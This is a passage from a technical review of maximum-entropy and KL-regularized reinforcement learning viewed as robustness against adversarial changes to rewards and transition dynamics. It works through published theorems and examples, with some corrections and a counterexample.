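where 1/β is the temperature. The solution is the softmax policy, proportional to p₀(x) exp(βU(x)).

Ortega and Lee rewrote the information cost using the convex conjugate. Up to a constant, which does not affect the policy, their result is

**−(1/β) KL(p‖p₀) = min over c of [ −Σ p(x) c(x) + (1/β) Σ p₀(x)(exp(βc(x)) − 1) ].**

To check this, we set the derivative with respect to c(x) to zero, which gives p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βc(x)), so c(x) = (1/β) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)). Then the second sum is zero, and the first is the KL term.

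In the resulting game, the agent commits to p, and an adversary then subtracts c(x) from the payoff of each action. In return for each cut, the adversary transfers to the agent an amount that grows exponentially with the size of the cut. If c(x) is negative, the action's payoff rises and the agent makes a transfer to the adversary instead. The adversary's best response is to cut the payoffs of actions that the agent plays more often than the default and to raise the others. The transfers in the two directions then cancel exactly.

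The table shows this for two actions with payoffs 1 and 0, a uniform default and β = 1.

| Policy | Change to action 1 | Change to action 2 | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | −0.69 | raised without limit | 0.31 |
| Softmax: 73% action 1, 27% action 2 | −0.38 | +0.62 | 0.62 |
| Even split | none | none | 0.50 |

Against the softmax policy, the adversary brings both payoffs to 0.62. Ortega and Lee proved that, at the solution, every action has the same payoff after the adversary's changes, so the agent is indifferent among the actions it plays. If one action were still better, the agent would gain by playing it more. In problems with many steps, the corresponding condition also involves the values of later states.

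Their analysis covers a single decision. They argue that this loses no generality, because an agent can choose a complete policy once at the start. However, they accept that the reduction hides the dynamics. The analysis therefore does not show which rewards the adversary would change in which states.

The same method produces an adversary for other convex regularizers. In portfolio theory, the usual quadratic penalty on risk corresponds to a quadratic penalty on the adversary's changes to the returns. Without a regularizer, the adversary cannot change anything. As with Bertsimas and Copenhaver's norm penalties in regression, the existence of a matching adversary is little evidence in favor of a penalty, and Ortega and Lee call their own adversary "imaginary".

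### Hidden goals and adversarial rewards

An ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, yet maximum-entropy methods, whose policies are always random, performed well on ordinary tasks. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) asked which problem these methods solve optimally. They found the usual explanations inadequate. Exploration, for example, does not explain why the final policy should be random, and many researchers evaluate a deterministic version of the random policy they train. Eysenbach and Levine proposed two problems with uncertain rewards as the answer.

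In one of them, the agent repeats a task until it succeeds, without knowing the goal. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and the agent opens one jar per attempt. An agent that opens the left jar with probability x needs 0.8/x + 0.2/(1 − x) attempts on average. If it always opens the left jar, it never succeeds when the cookie is in the right one. If it opens the left jar 80 per cent of the time, it needs 2 attempts on average. The lowest possible average is 1.8, at x = 2/3. In general, the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning finds them if the reward is half the logarithm of the belief. This assumes that the agent must use the same policy on every attempt. If it could remember its first failure, it would try the other jar next and need 1.2 attempts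 on average.

The other problem has an adversary who chooses the reward function. Eysenbach and Levine start from the fact behind Grünwald and Dawid's theorem, that the entropy of a distribution is the smallest expected log loss any forecast q can achieve. Applying it to the actions in every state gives, for every policy π,

**E[Σ r(s,a)] + entropy of π = min over q of E[Σ (r(s,a) − ln q(a|s))].**

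The left side is the maximum-entropy objective at temperature 1. The right side is the worst-case return over the set of rewards r − ln q, where q can be any policy. The agent now has the role Nature had in the forecasting game, choosing the distribution and benefiting from being hard to predict. The adversary does best by setting q = π, which adds the least reward to the actions the agent plays most.

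This equality of returns holds for every policy, which makes it the strongest kind of equivalence. But −ln q is never negative, so every reward in the set is at least as high as the original. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that these rewards are "easier". In their example, actions 1 and 2 have rewards of 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy policy chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time and has a guaranteed reward of 2.31, more than either original reward. Under the original rewards it earns 1.73 on average, less than the 2 it would get by always choosing action 1.

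Adding a constant to every reward in the set does not change the best policy. Subtracting ln|A|, here ln 2, from each one lowers the guarantee to 1.62 and brings the original reward into the set, where it corresponds to a uniform q. The set then consists of the rewards that Ortega and Lee's adversary could produce with no net penalty.

This shift also explains a result that surprised Eysenbach and Levine. The rewards in the set at temperature α are r − α ln q, and the set shrinks as α rises, which suggests that more entropy means less robustness. It shrinks because the entropy bonus grows with α, so the rewards in the set must exceed r by more. Subtracting α ln|A| from every reward makes the set grow with α and lets the adversary cut the reward of any one action by up to α ln|A|.

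Eysenbach and Levine checked the equivalence on ten problems with five actions and noisy rewards. Maximum-entropy learning converged to the best worst-case reward. They compared it with fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly responds to the other's average past behaviour. Fictitious play failed when it was given only the reward of the action taken, but came close to the best worst-case reward when it was given the rewards of all five actions.

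### The converse theorem

The set r − ln q has a fixed shape, and a user may care about a different set R. Eysenbach and Levine proved that for any set R of reward functions there is a single reward for which the maximum-entropy policy is an optimal robust policy for R. The proof takes an optimal robust policy π\* and sets the reward to ln π\*(a|s). The maximum-entropy objective becomes

E[Σ (ln π\*(a|s) − ln π(a|s))],

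which is minus the expected sum of the KL divergences from π to π\* in the states visited. It is at most zero, and it reaches zero when π = π\*.

This helps little in practice, since writing down the reward requires π\*, the solution of the robust problem. For the L2 ball in the two-action example of the first section, π\* is the 65–35 mixture, so the reward would be ln 0.65 = −0.43 for action 1 and ln 0.35 = −1.05 for action 2. If π\* is deterministic, as it was for the L∞ ball, the reward is minus infinity for every action that π\* does not choose.

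The proof also doesn't depend on π\* being robust. Any policy, however bad, is the maximum-entropy solution when the reward is the logarithm of that policy. This is the weaker kind of equivalence, where only the optimal policies agree. The optimal value of the regularized problem is always zero, while the guaranteed reward in the L2 example is 0.56.

Eysenbach and Levine concede that someone still has to perform robust optimization to find "this magical reward function", but they suggest that this work "might be amortized": one person could solve the robust problem once, and others could then train on the resulting reward with ordinary methods. But anyone who has the reward ln π\* can recover π\* without training by taking the exponential. And if the environment's transitions change, training on the same reward still leads to π\*, which may no longer be robust.

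They also note that entropy plays a limited role here. An optimal robust policy already maximizes the ordinary return for some weighted average of the rewards in R, but other policies may maximize it too. Adding entropy makes the solution unique, and they leave open which other regularizers would do the same.

A more useful proposal in the same work avoids the need for π\*. It looks for a reward r whose own robust set, enlarged to include any higher rewards, contains R. This requires, in every state and for every r′ in R,

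Σₐ exp(r(s,a) − r′(s,a)) ≤ 1.

The maximum-entropy objective for r is then a lower bound on the worst-case return over R. The method alternates between finding the r that maximizes the bound, which is a convex problem, and computing the softmax policy for that r. The combined search over r and the policy need not be convex. On ten single-step problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, the method reached 91 per cent of the best worst-case reward on average. Choosing actions uniformly reached 60 per cent, and always playing the single action with the best worst-case reward reached 56 per cent.

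### Observations on robots

Meanwhile, roboticists had reported a different kind of robustness. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues introduced soft Q-learning, a maximum-entropy method for continuous actions, in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017). They suggested that an agent that has learned many ways to do a task has more options for recovering from an adversarial disturbance. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues used soft Q-learning to teach a robot arm to stack Lego blocks with under two hours of training, and described the policy as extremely robust to perturbations.

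The most detailed evidence came from Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on flat ground for about two hours with soft actor-critic, another maximum-entropy method. The robot recovered in all ten tests from pushes that were not part of its training. It also succeeded in all ten tests on a slope, wooden blocks and steps. In simulation, a policy trained the same way withstood sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons, compared with 130 newtons for the best policy from 1,000 training runs with proximal policy optimization, a widely used alternative.

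These results do not isolate the effect of entropy, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways and the comparison did not include soft actor-critic with the entropy term removed. Haarnoja and colleagues wrote that they "suspect" entropy maximization caused the results with simulated pushes. For the real robot, they and a companion report, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), stated this as fact.

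The theory available by 2019 could not settle whether maximum-entropy RL makes a robot robust to a push or a slope. Such disturbances change how the robot moves from one state to the next, whereas the equality that Eysenbach and Levine had proved covers changes in the rewards. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), they set out to prove robustness to these disturbances. They wrote that others had conjectured and observed it but that, to their knowledge, no one had proved it.

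## Policy regularizers and the reward changes they guard against, 2021 to 2025

Eysenbach and Levine based their 2021 proof about disturbed dynamics on a theorem about changed rewards, which extends the equality they published in 2019. Both results apply only to Shannon entropy. Over the next few years, other researchers found the matching adversary for a much wider class of regularizers and worked out which reward functions it can choose. They disagreed with Eysenbach and Levine about whether the adversary can choose the reward that the agent trains on.

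The adversary lowers the reward r(s,a) by Δr(s,a), so the new reward is r′ = r − Δr and a negative Δr raises the reward. The regularizer has strength 1/β.

### A price for every reward function

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) lets the objective be any concave function R(μ) of the occupancy measure μ, whose entries are scaled to sum to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes ⟨μ, r⟩, the sum of μ(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions. A regularized problem maximizes ⟨μ, r⟩ − (1/β)Ω(μ), where Ω is convex.

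Under a mild continuity condition, a concave function is the lower envelope of the linear functions that lie above it. Each of these has the form ⟨μ, r′⟩ + c, so its slope r′ can serve as a reward function. The smallest c that keeps the linear function above R is the maximum of R(μ) − ⟨μ, r′⟩, which in the notation of convex conjugates is (−R)\*(−r′). Hence

R(μ) = min over r′ of [⟨μ, r′⟩ + (−R)\*(−r′)].

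The next step is to maximize both sides over the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. These form a compact convex set, and the bracket is linear in μ and convex in r′, so a minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to trade places:

**max over μ of R(μ) = min over r′ of [best ordinary return under r′ + (−R)\*(−r′)].**

For a regularized problem, the last term is (1/β)Ω\*(β(r − r′)), the penalty on the adversary for changing the reward from r to r′.

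Soft actor-critic in effect penalizes the KL divergence from the uniform policy. Husain and colleagues show that the price is then

(1/β) × [max over s of Σₐ (1/|A|) exp(βΔr(s,a)) − 1].

This is the exponential penalty that Ortega and Lee found for a single decision, except that only the state with the largest sum counts toward the adversary's penalty. Large reward reductions carry a very large penalty, and raising the rewards of other actions in the same state offsets part of it.

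The formula also covers problems with no reward function, such as imitation learning, where R(μ) can be minus the KL divergence from an expert's occupancy measure. The adversary's penalty is then the average of exp(−r′) over the state-action pairs the expert visits, minus 1. The adversary benefits from low rewards everywhere but incurs a large penalty for them where the expert goes.

Husain and colleagues also proved that the regularized policy is an optimal ordinary policy for the worst-case reward r\*. They found this striking, but it is a weak property. If the price never falls when the adversary cuts more, as with soft actor-critic, their own analysis gives a worst-case reward of the form

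r\*(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

for some function V. Along any path the discounted terms cancel, leaving only V at the starting state. Every policy therefore has the same return under r\*, and a policy that acts uniformly at random is just as optimal as the regularized one.

A second theorem links the regularized problem to Q-learning, which trains an estimate of the q-values to satisfy the Bellman equation. The dual problem penalizes the error in that equation through the conjugate of Ω. If Ω is the sum of squared occupancies, the penalty is a squared error, the usual loss in deep Q-learning. Exact equality requires a conjugate that never decreases, but a square decreases as a negative error rises toward zero, so the theorem yields only an inequality for the ordinary squared loss.

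The main duality is a single equation for the whole problem. It does not yield a Bellman operator, because the penalty depends on the entire reward table at once and does not split into one term per state. Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025) add in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* that equivalences of this form hold at the optimum but may fail for a given policy. This is a fair criticism of the final equation, which already contains the best policy. The envelope formula one step earlier holds for every policy, but it still gives no way to compute values state by state.

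Husain and colleagues tested soft actor-critic on rewards that differed from the training reward. In Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, they added about 5 to every training reward of −5 or less and then measured performance on the true reward over 1,000 episodes. Some entropy regularization gave better results than none, but a strength of 1 hurt performance. The same pattern appeared in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, when they added about 3 to every reward of 0 or less.

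The duality does not explain these gains. Reward in Pendulum depends almost entirely on the pole's position and speed, so switching from the training reward to the true one cuts the reward for nearly every action in a bad state by 5. Under the theorem's measure, such a cut counts as (exp(5β) − 1)/β, which is always more than 5. The return per step cannot fall by more than 5 anyway, so the theorem adds no protection. Entropy may have helped for another reason, such as better exploration.

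### The rewards behind a KL penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replaced the price with a hard limit. They noticed that the adversary's best response to any policy has a price of exactly zero. Forbidding all changes with a positive price therefore leaves the worst case as it was. For a KL penalty with reference policy π₀, the limit in each state is

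**Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(βΔr(s,a)) ≤ 1.**

A short argument confirms this. Call the sum on the left Z, and let q(a) = π₀(a) exp(βΔr(a))/Z, which is a probability distribution. The KL divergence from π to q cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

π·Δr ≤ (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) + (1/β) ln Z.

If Z ≤ 1, the last term is at most zero, so the expected cut is at most the KL penalty. The two are equal when Z = 1 and q = π, which means that

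**Δr(s,a) = (1/β) ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)).**

This is the worst-case change, and it matches the adversary's best response in Ortega and Lee's game.

For any policy, summing the inequality over the states it visits shows that its return under every reward function in the set is at least its regularized return under the original reward.

Eysenbach and Levine give an example with rewards 2 and 1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the best regularized policy plays action 1 with probability 0.73, and both worst-case rewards equal the regularized value, 1.62. True rewards of 1.4 and 3 also lie in the set, because Z = 0.98, and the policy earns 1.83 under them.

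The set leaves out some natural errors. Suppose the first reward is really 1.5 and the second is correct. Then Z = 1.32, which is over the limit, and the policy earns only 1.37. Within the set, the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another. Because the exponential is convex, the limit implies that the average reward under the reference policy cannot fall. A KL penalty therefore guards against errors in how rewards compare within a state, but not against a general overestimate. For rewards outside the set, the inequality still gives a weaker guarantee, lower by (1/β) ln Z, which is 1.34 when the first reward is really 1.5.

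The largest possible cut to a single action's reward is (1/β) ln(1/π₀(a)), and it requires very large increases in the rewards of the other actions. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, the limit is 0.11 for action 1 and 2.30 for action 2. The penalty therefore gives little protection against overestimating the reward of an action that the reference policy already favours.

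Brekelmans and colleagues plotted these sets for two actions. Under strong regularization, the boundary is almost a straight line, and along it the adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising the other's, at a rate set by the reference policy. As regularization weakens, the boundary bends towards a right angle, until in the limit the adversary can only raise rewards.

### The advantage function and the grid world

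At the optimum, the worst-case change has a familiar meaning. The optimal policy for a KL penalty is π₀(a|s) exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))), where V(s) is the regularized value of the state and Q(s,a) is the corresponding q-value. Substituting this policy into the formula for the worst-case change gives

**Δr(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).**

This is the advantage function, the standard measure of how much an action's value exceeds the state's value. The adversary subtracts each action's advantage, so all actions then look equally good. Ortega and Lee had proved this indifference for a single decision. In a problem with many steps, the adversary therefore makes large changes in states where the choice of action matters a great deal and small ones where it hardly matters. For a policy that is not optimal, the worst-case change still exists but does not make the actions equally good.

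Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated this in a grid world where an agent receives 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. They trained policies at three strengths of regularization, with a discount factor of 0.99, and calculated the worst-case reward change for every move. On the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. The changes are large and the regularized value is low under strong regularization, while under weak regularization the changes are small and the policy is almost deterministic. In each state, the adjusted values of the moves matched, confirming that the policies were optimal. The example shows what the theory implies for a known problem, but it does not test the policies on a reward that turned out to be wrong.

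The same analysis covers α-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence at α = 1. At α = 2 with a uniform reference policy, the penalty is a multiple of the negative Tsallis entropy plus a constant. If actions 1 and 2 have rewards 4 and 1, and β = 1, the agent always plays action 1. The adversary lowers the first reward to 3.5 and raises the second to 2.5, but action 1 is still strictly better. A deterministic policy can therefore have this kind of guarantee, and the indifference property holds only for actions that the agent plays.

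### The budget in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem

For a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, Eysenbach and Levine let the adversary choose any reward r′ for which

E[Σₜ ln Σₐ exp(r(sₜ,a) − r′(sₜ,a))] ≤ ε,

where the expectation is over the states that π visits. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the inner sum. Their theorem states that, for some ε > 0, the worst-case return over this set equals the maximum-entropy objective at temperature 1. The limit applies to the average over visited states, so the adversary can make large changes in some states if it makes smaller ones elsewhere. This also makes the set depend on the policy.

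The equality is exact only if ε = 0. In a single step, the inequality behind the KL set, now without a reference policy, becomes

π·Δr ≤ ln Σₐ exp(Δr(a)) − H(π) ≤ ε − H(π),

and the adversary can reach this limit. The worst-case reward is therefore

**π·r + H(π) − ε.**

With many steps, the total is also lower by ε. In the proof, Eysenbach and Levine replace the limit with a penalty term and leave out the constant −ε. This omission changes the return under the worst reward, but not which reward is worst. The theorem requires a positive ε, whereas the proof also allows zero. Leaving out the constant has little practical effect, because subtracting the same ε from every policy's score does not change how the policies rank.

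The budget matters more when the goal is to protect against a particular error. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses a number a between −10 and 10, and the reward includes a penalty (a − a\*)² for missing a target a\*. The adversary moves the target by a distance d and halves the weight of the penalty. Evaluating the integral gives a budget of about d² + 0.92 per step for this change. The paper prints an additional ln 20, which the integral does not produce. Covering a shift of 1 therefore takes a budget of about 1.92, and the guaranteed reward falls by the same amount.

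The experiments tested the theorem on four continuous-control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of benchmarks. They compared soft actor-critic with SVG-0, a policy-gradient method that served as ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a version of fictitious play that uses an adversarial reward in every update. The test reward was the theoretical worst case, r − ln π. Soft actor-critic and SVG-0 both learned to earn high ordinary rewards, but only soft actor-critic did well on the worst-case reward.

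This result is close to a restatement of the theorem. The worst-case return with ε = 0 is the maximum-entropy objective, so the test shows that an algorithm trained on this objective scores better on it than algorithms trained on something else. A nearly deterministic policy also scores badly because −ln π is very low for the actions it chooses. It is also unclear whether the training objective matched the test. The entropy coefficient in training was 1/5, but r − ln π is the worst case for a coefficient of 1, unless the rewards were five times as large.

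### Is the training reward in the set?

Eysenbach and Levine wrote that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues disputed this and the related suggestion that more entropy could mean less robustness. They argued that both come from analysing entropy instead of the KL divergence from the uniform policy, which they considered better. Switching to KL subtracts the constant (1/β) ln|A| from every reward in the set, the same shift that brought the original reward into Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 set. This shift leaves the policy unchanged in most problems.

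In the two-action example, the shift lowers both worst-case rewards, and therefore the guarantee, from 2.31 to 1.62. With a budget of ε = ln 2, Eysenbach and Levine's set is exactly the KL set for this example.

The dispute is therefore about bookkeeping, since the policy behaves the same way under either description. But only the KL value is a valid guarantee for the reward the agent trains on, and the entropy value exceeds it by more as regularization becomes stronger:

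| Strength 1/β | Probability of action 1 | Average under the original rewards | Guarantee, KL | Guarantee, entropy | Largest cut to one action in the KL set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.73 | 1.62 | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 52% | 1.52 | 1.51 | 8.44 | 6.93 |

At a strength of 10, the entropy-regularized value is more than four times the best original reward, because almost all of it is the entropy bonus. As expected of a robust method, the guarantee in the KL columns falls as the set grows, from near the best reward towards the average reward of the uniform policy.

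For continuous actions, whether the entropy set contains the original reward depends on the units of the action, which is another reason to prefer the KL divergence. A probability density can exceed 1, so −ln π can be negative and the adversary can sometimes lower a reward. The set with ε = 0 contains the original reward only if the volume of the action space is at most 1, and rescaling the actions changes that volume without changing the problem.

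The constant does affect the policy if the number of steps or available actions depends on what the agent does. Jiralerspong and colleagues studied a case in which an agent builds an object, such as a protein, one part at a time and receives a reward when it stops. Entropy adds a bonus at every step, so the agent prefers states that lead to many different objects, even poor ones, an effect they call accumulation.

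For instance, suppose an agent has built the best possible sequence and can either stop or add exactly five more letters from an alphabet of 20. There are 3.2 million longer sequences, each with a reward lower by 10. At temperature 1, the maximum-entropy agent stops less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent with a KL penalty towards choosing uniformly at each step stops 99.9 per cent of the time. But the KL penalty has the opposite fault, dilution. If a single good sequence lies several steps ahead among many bad ones, averaging over the options at each step can hide it.

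### Sets that depend on the policy and sets that do not

Derman and colleagues also connected KL and Tsallis regularization to reward changes, but with a separate interval for each action. As Brekelmans and colleagues describe this approach, the end of each interval is the worst-case change for the agent's current policy. With a KL penalty, the reward of action a may take any value from r(s,a) − (1/β) ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) upwards. (Under the sign convention used here and in most of their paper, the formula they print would instead allow unlimited cuts.)

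The intervals must depend on the policy. If they were fixed, the set would be (s,a)-rectangular and the penalty would be linear in the action probabilities, which is the same as using a different reward table. A fixed set can produce a nonlinear penalty such as entropy only if it links the reward changes for different actions within a state, as the KL set does. Brekelmans and colleagues label that set with the policy π, but its constraint for each state depends on π₀ and β, not on π.

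The table compares the sets for the policy that plays action 1 with probability 0.73, when the original rewards are 2 and 1 and β = 1.

| Set | Rewards (r₁, r₂) it contains | Guarantee | Contains (2, 1)? | Contains (1.4, 3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ε = 0 | exp(2 − r₁) + exp(1 − r₂) ≤ 1 | 2.31 | no | no |
| KL | exp(2 − r₁) + exp(1 − r₂) ≤ 2 | 1.62 | yes | yes |
| Intervals for this policy | both rewards at least 1.62 | 1.62 | no | no |

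The interval set and the KL set give the same guarantee, but the interval set is much smaller. It leaves out even the original rewards, because the second one is below 1.62. Its guarantee is also nearly self-evident, since any policy earns at least 1.62 if both rewards are at least 1.62. The KL set is the union of the interval sets of all policies, because increasing the cuts in any KL-set change until Z = 1 gives the worst-case change for some policy.

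A fixed set fits the usual definition of a robust MDP. Jiralerspong and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, which they call the Fenchel-robust theorem. Let Ω be a convex regularizer of the action probabilities in a state, and let the adversary choose any change that satisfies

**Ω\*(Δr) ≤ 0.**

Then the robust Bellman operator and the regularized Bellman operator are identical for every policy and every value function. This is the strongest of the three kinds of equivalence. Because the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, the equivalence also gives a state-by-state recursion, which the duality of Husain and colleagues lacks.

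The proof depends on the claim that the support function of this set, evaluated at a policy π, is Ω(π), which Jiralerspong and colleagues state without deriving. Doubling the argument of a support function doubles its value. Entropy does not have this property, but this does not contradict the claim, because the property only relates vectors that are multiples of each other, and no two different probability vectors are.

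If Ω\*(Δr) ≤ 0, then π·Δr ≤ Ω(π) for every policy π by the definition of the conjugate, so the support function is at most Ω(π). To show that it is also at least Ω(π), we subtract Ω\*(y) from each entry of an arbitrary vector y. Action probabilities sum to 1, so this lowers both π·y, for every π, and the conjugate by Ω\*(y). The conjugate of the shifted vector is therefore zero, so the vector is in the set, and its inner product with π is π·y − Ω\*(y). The supremum of this value over all y is the conjugate of the conjugate, which equals Ω(π) if Ω is closed and convex.

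A function is closed if it does not jump upwards at the edge of its domain. The theorem's wording omits this condition. For example, a penalty of 0 for every mixed policy and 1 for every deterministic one is convex but not closed, and no set of rewards produces it. All commonly used regularizers are closed.

Every closed convex regularizer has a matching set of reward changes, so a user has to check whether that set plausibly describes the errors in the reward. Jiralerspong and colleagues checked this for a problem in which a learned model predicts the quality of each object and the true quality may differ. They found the set for entropy regularization inadequate because it never contains the model's prediction, and in a problem with many steps it moves further from that prediction at each step.

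Their alternative mixes the two penalties, with weight q on the KL divergence from a distribution d and weight 1 − q on negative entropy. The limit on the adversary becomes

Σₐ d(a)^q exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1.

(Their printed version has an extra factor of 1/β, which does not follow from the conjugate.) For q between 0 and 1, this set still excludes the original reward but contains rewards in which one action is worse than predicted. The largest cut to an action's reward is (q/β) ln(1/d(a)), which is proportional to q. In their algorithm, d is a softmax of the agent's current Q-values, so the set changes during training. The theorem for fixed sets applies only if d is held constant.

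They tested the method on designing variants of green fluorescent protein, a chain of 237 amino acids. The score was the average predicted quality of the best distinct candidates. A generative flow network, which samples objects in proportion to the exponential of their reward, scored 1.90. The new method scored 2.44 with q = 0, 2.95 with q = 0.25 and 2.05 with q = 1, so a mixture did better than either penalty alone. The model that predicted quality also supplied the training reward, so the scores measure how well each method balances accumulation against dilution. Testing robustness would have required measuring the proteins themselves.

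## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning under changed dynamics, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine published a second theorem to cover disturbances such as pushes and slopes. It treats a change in the transition probabilities as a kind of change in the reward. Later papers cite it as the proof that maximum-entropy RL is robust to changed dynamics. The theorem as printed fails on a very simple problem, but a weaker version holds.

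### The theorem

Episodes last T steps without discounting, every reward is positive, and the entropy coefficient is 1. The nominal transition model is p, and the adversary's is p̃. The maximum-entropy objective J(π; p, r) is the return plus the total entropy of the policy's actions.

To be robust for a reward r, the agent has to train on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) ln r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a).

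The logarithm gives low rewards more weight, as in earlier work on risk-averse agents. The second term, the entropy of the next state, favors unpredictable transitions, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to be harder for an adversary to exploit.

They measure the distance between the two models along a path by

d(p, p̃) = Σₜ ln Σ p(s′|sₜ,a′) / p̃(s′|sₜ,a′),

where the inner sum runs over all actions a′ and next states s′. The distance is large if the adversary makes a common transition rare. The adversary may choose any p̃ for which the expected distance, over paths that the policy takes under the nominal model, is at most ε. As in the reward theorem, the limit applies only on average. The theorem states that, for some ε larger than the policy's entropy,

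**min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp(J(π; p, r̄) + ln T).**

A lemma then shows that the set is not trivially small by calculating ε. This value equals T times the sum of the average entropies of the next state and the action, so it is at least the policy's total entropy. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a larger entropy coefficient makes the policy robust to a larger set of models. Many implementations adjust the coefficient to keep the policy's entropy above a minimum, which on this reading also puts a lower bound on the size of the set.

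Eysenbach and Levine's main example has a one-dimensional state and action, both between −10 and 10. The next state is normally distributed around As + Ba with standard deviation 1. The adversary raises the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the mean by β. The integral gives a distance of about β²/2 + 4.61 per step, so the largest shift grows roughly with the square root of the budget. (The paper prints a constant equal to 5.65, which does not match the integral.) The adversary has to add noise because, as they note, the distance is infinite if the variance stays the same. In a 2021 blog post about the result, Eysenbach omits this condition and describes the set as all shifts of the expected next state below a certain size.

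### A case where the inequality fails

The following check is not from the paper. It uses two states, two actions and 10 steps, with a reward of 1 everywhere. The policy chooses each action half the time, and every action leads to each state half the time.

The reward never changes, so the return is 10 under any transition model. The policy's entropy of ln 2 per step adds 6.93, so the left side of the inequality is 16.93 whatever the adversary does. On the right side, the logarithm of the reward is zero, so the pessimistic reward is the next-state entropy, ln 2. Adding the policy's entropy brings the total to 20 ln 2 = 13.86. The right side is therefore 10 × 2²⁰, or 10,485,760.

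The lemma gives ε = 13.86 for this problem. The nominal model has exactly this distance from itself, since the inner sum has four terms equal to 1. Every other model has a larger distance, so the set contains only the nominal model. The theorem's inequality then becomes 16.93 ≥ 10,485,760, which is false.

No other budget helps, because a larger one only adds models under which the return is still 10, and a smaller one leaves the set empty. An empty set satisfies the theorem as worded, which guarantees only that some ε exists, but the lemma was supposed to rule out empty sets. The lemma's lower bound on ε is the policy's total entropy, which is 6.93 here, and a budget of that size still leaves the set empty. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the set is empty unless ε is at least T ln|A|, the largest total entropy any policy can have.

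There appears to be no published erratum.

### What survives

The error comes from one step of the proof, and the rest can be kept. Eysenbach and Levine first write the return under p̃ as an average over nominal paths, weighting each path by how much more likely p̃ makes it. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Using this fact twice gives

**ln(return under p̃) ≥ ln T + (1/T) E[Σ ln r] − E[Σ KL(p‖p̃)],**

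where the expectations are over paths under the nominal model. The proof next treats ln(p/p̃) as a reward cut for each pair of action and next state. The inequality behind the entropy set for rewards then shows that the expected KL term is at most the expected distance d minus the entropies of the actions and next states. Hence

**ln(return under p̃) ≥ J(π; p, r̄) + ln T − E[d(p, p̃)].**

This penalized form of the result holds for every policy and every transition model, and the guarantee weakens as the adversary moves further from the nominal model. Since E[d] is at most ε inside the set, the constrained version needs an extra −ε in the exponent. Eysenbach and Levine leave out this constant, as they did in the reward theorem. The omission shifted the guarantee in that theorem by ε, but it multiplies this one by exp(ε), which is about a million in the small case. With the constant restored,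 the bound in that case is exactly 10, the true return.

The proof also drops the requirement that the adversary's probabilities sum to 1. This generally lowers the minimum unless the policy is uniform, contrary to the claim in the proof that the minimum is unchanged. Because removing a restriction on the adversary can never raise the minimum, the corrected bound is still valid, though it may be loose.

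For a fixed ε, the missing constant is the same for every policy, so maximizing J(π; p, r̄) still maximizes the lower bound. But the size of the set no longer depends on the policy's entropy. The user chooses ε, and the entropy affects how much return the bound guarantees for that ε.

Even this role for entropy depends on how one measures changes in the transitions. Policy entropy is absent from the first inequality above and enters only in the second step, which can weaken the bound but never strengthen it. If one limits the expected KL divergence instead of d, training on ln r with no entropy bonus already maximizes the guarantee. Entropy matters for d because the inner sum counts every action equally, including those the agent seldom takes. An adversary limited by d therefore does best by concentrating its changes on the action the agent takes most often.

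Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related bound that does keep the −ε. They regularize with state entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its visits over the states. If d_π is the distribution of visited states under the nominal model, S the number of states and α the temperature, the bound for the average reward is

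exp(E[ln r] + α(H(d_π) − ln S) − ε).

The entropy term is never positive, so the guarantee cannot exceed nominal performance. The set limits how much the adversary can change the distribution of visited states, and it contains the nominal model even at ε = 0. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature leaves the set unchanged but lowers the bound, unless the policy is uniform. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim their bound is tight, and note that policy entropy often helps in their experiments.

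### How strong is the guarantee?

The corrected bound is usually far below the true worst case, partly because of the logarithm. If one of the two states in the small case gives a reward of 0.01 instead of 1, and the agent also starts in either state with equal probability, the expected return is 5.05 but the bound is 1.0, even though the set still contains only the nominal model.

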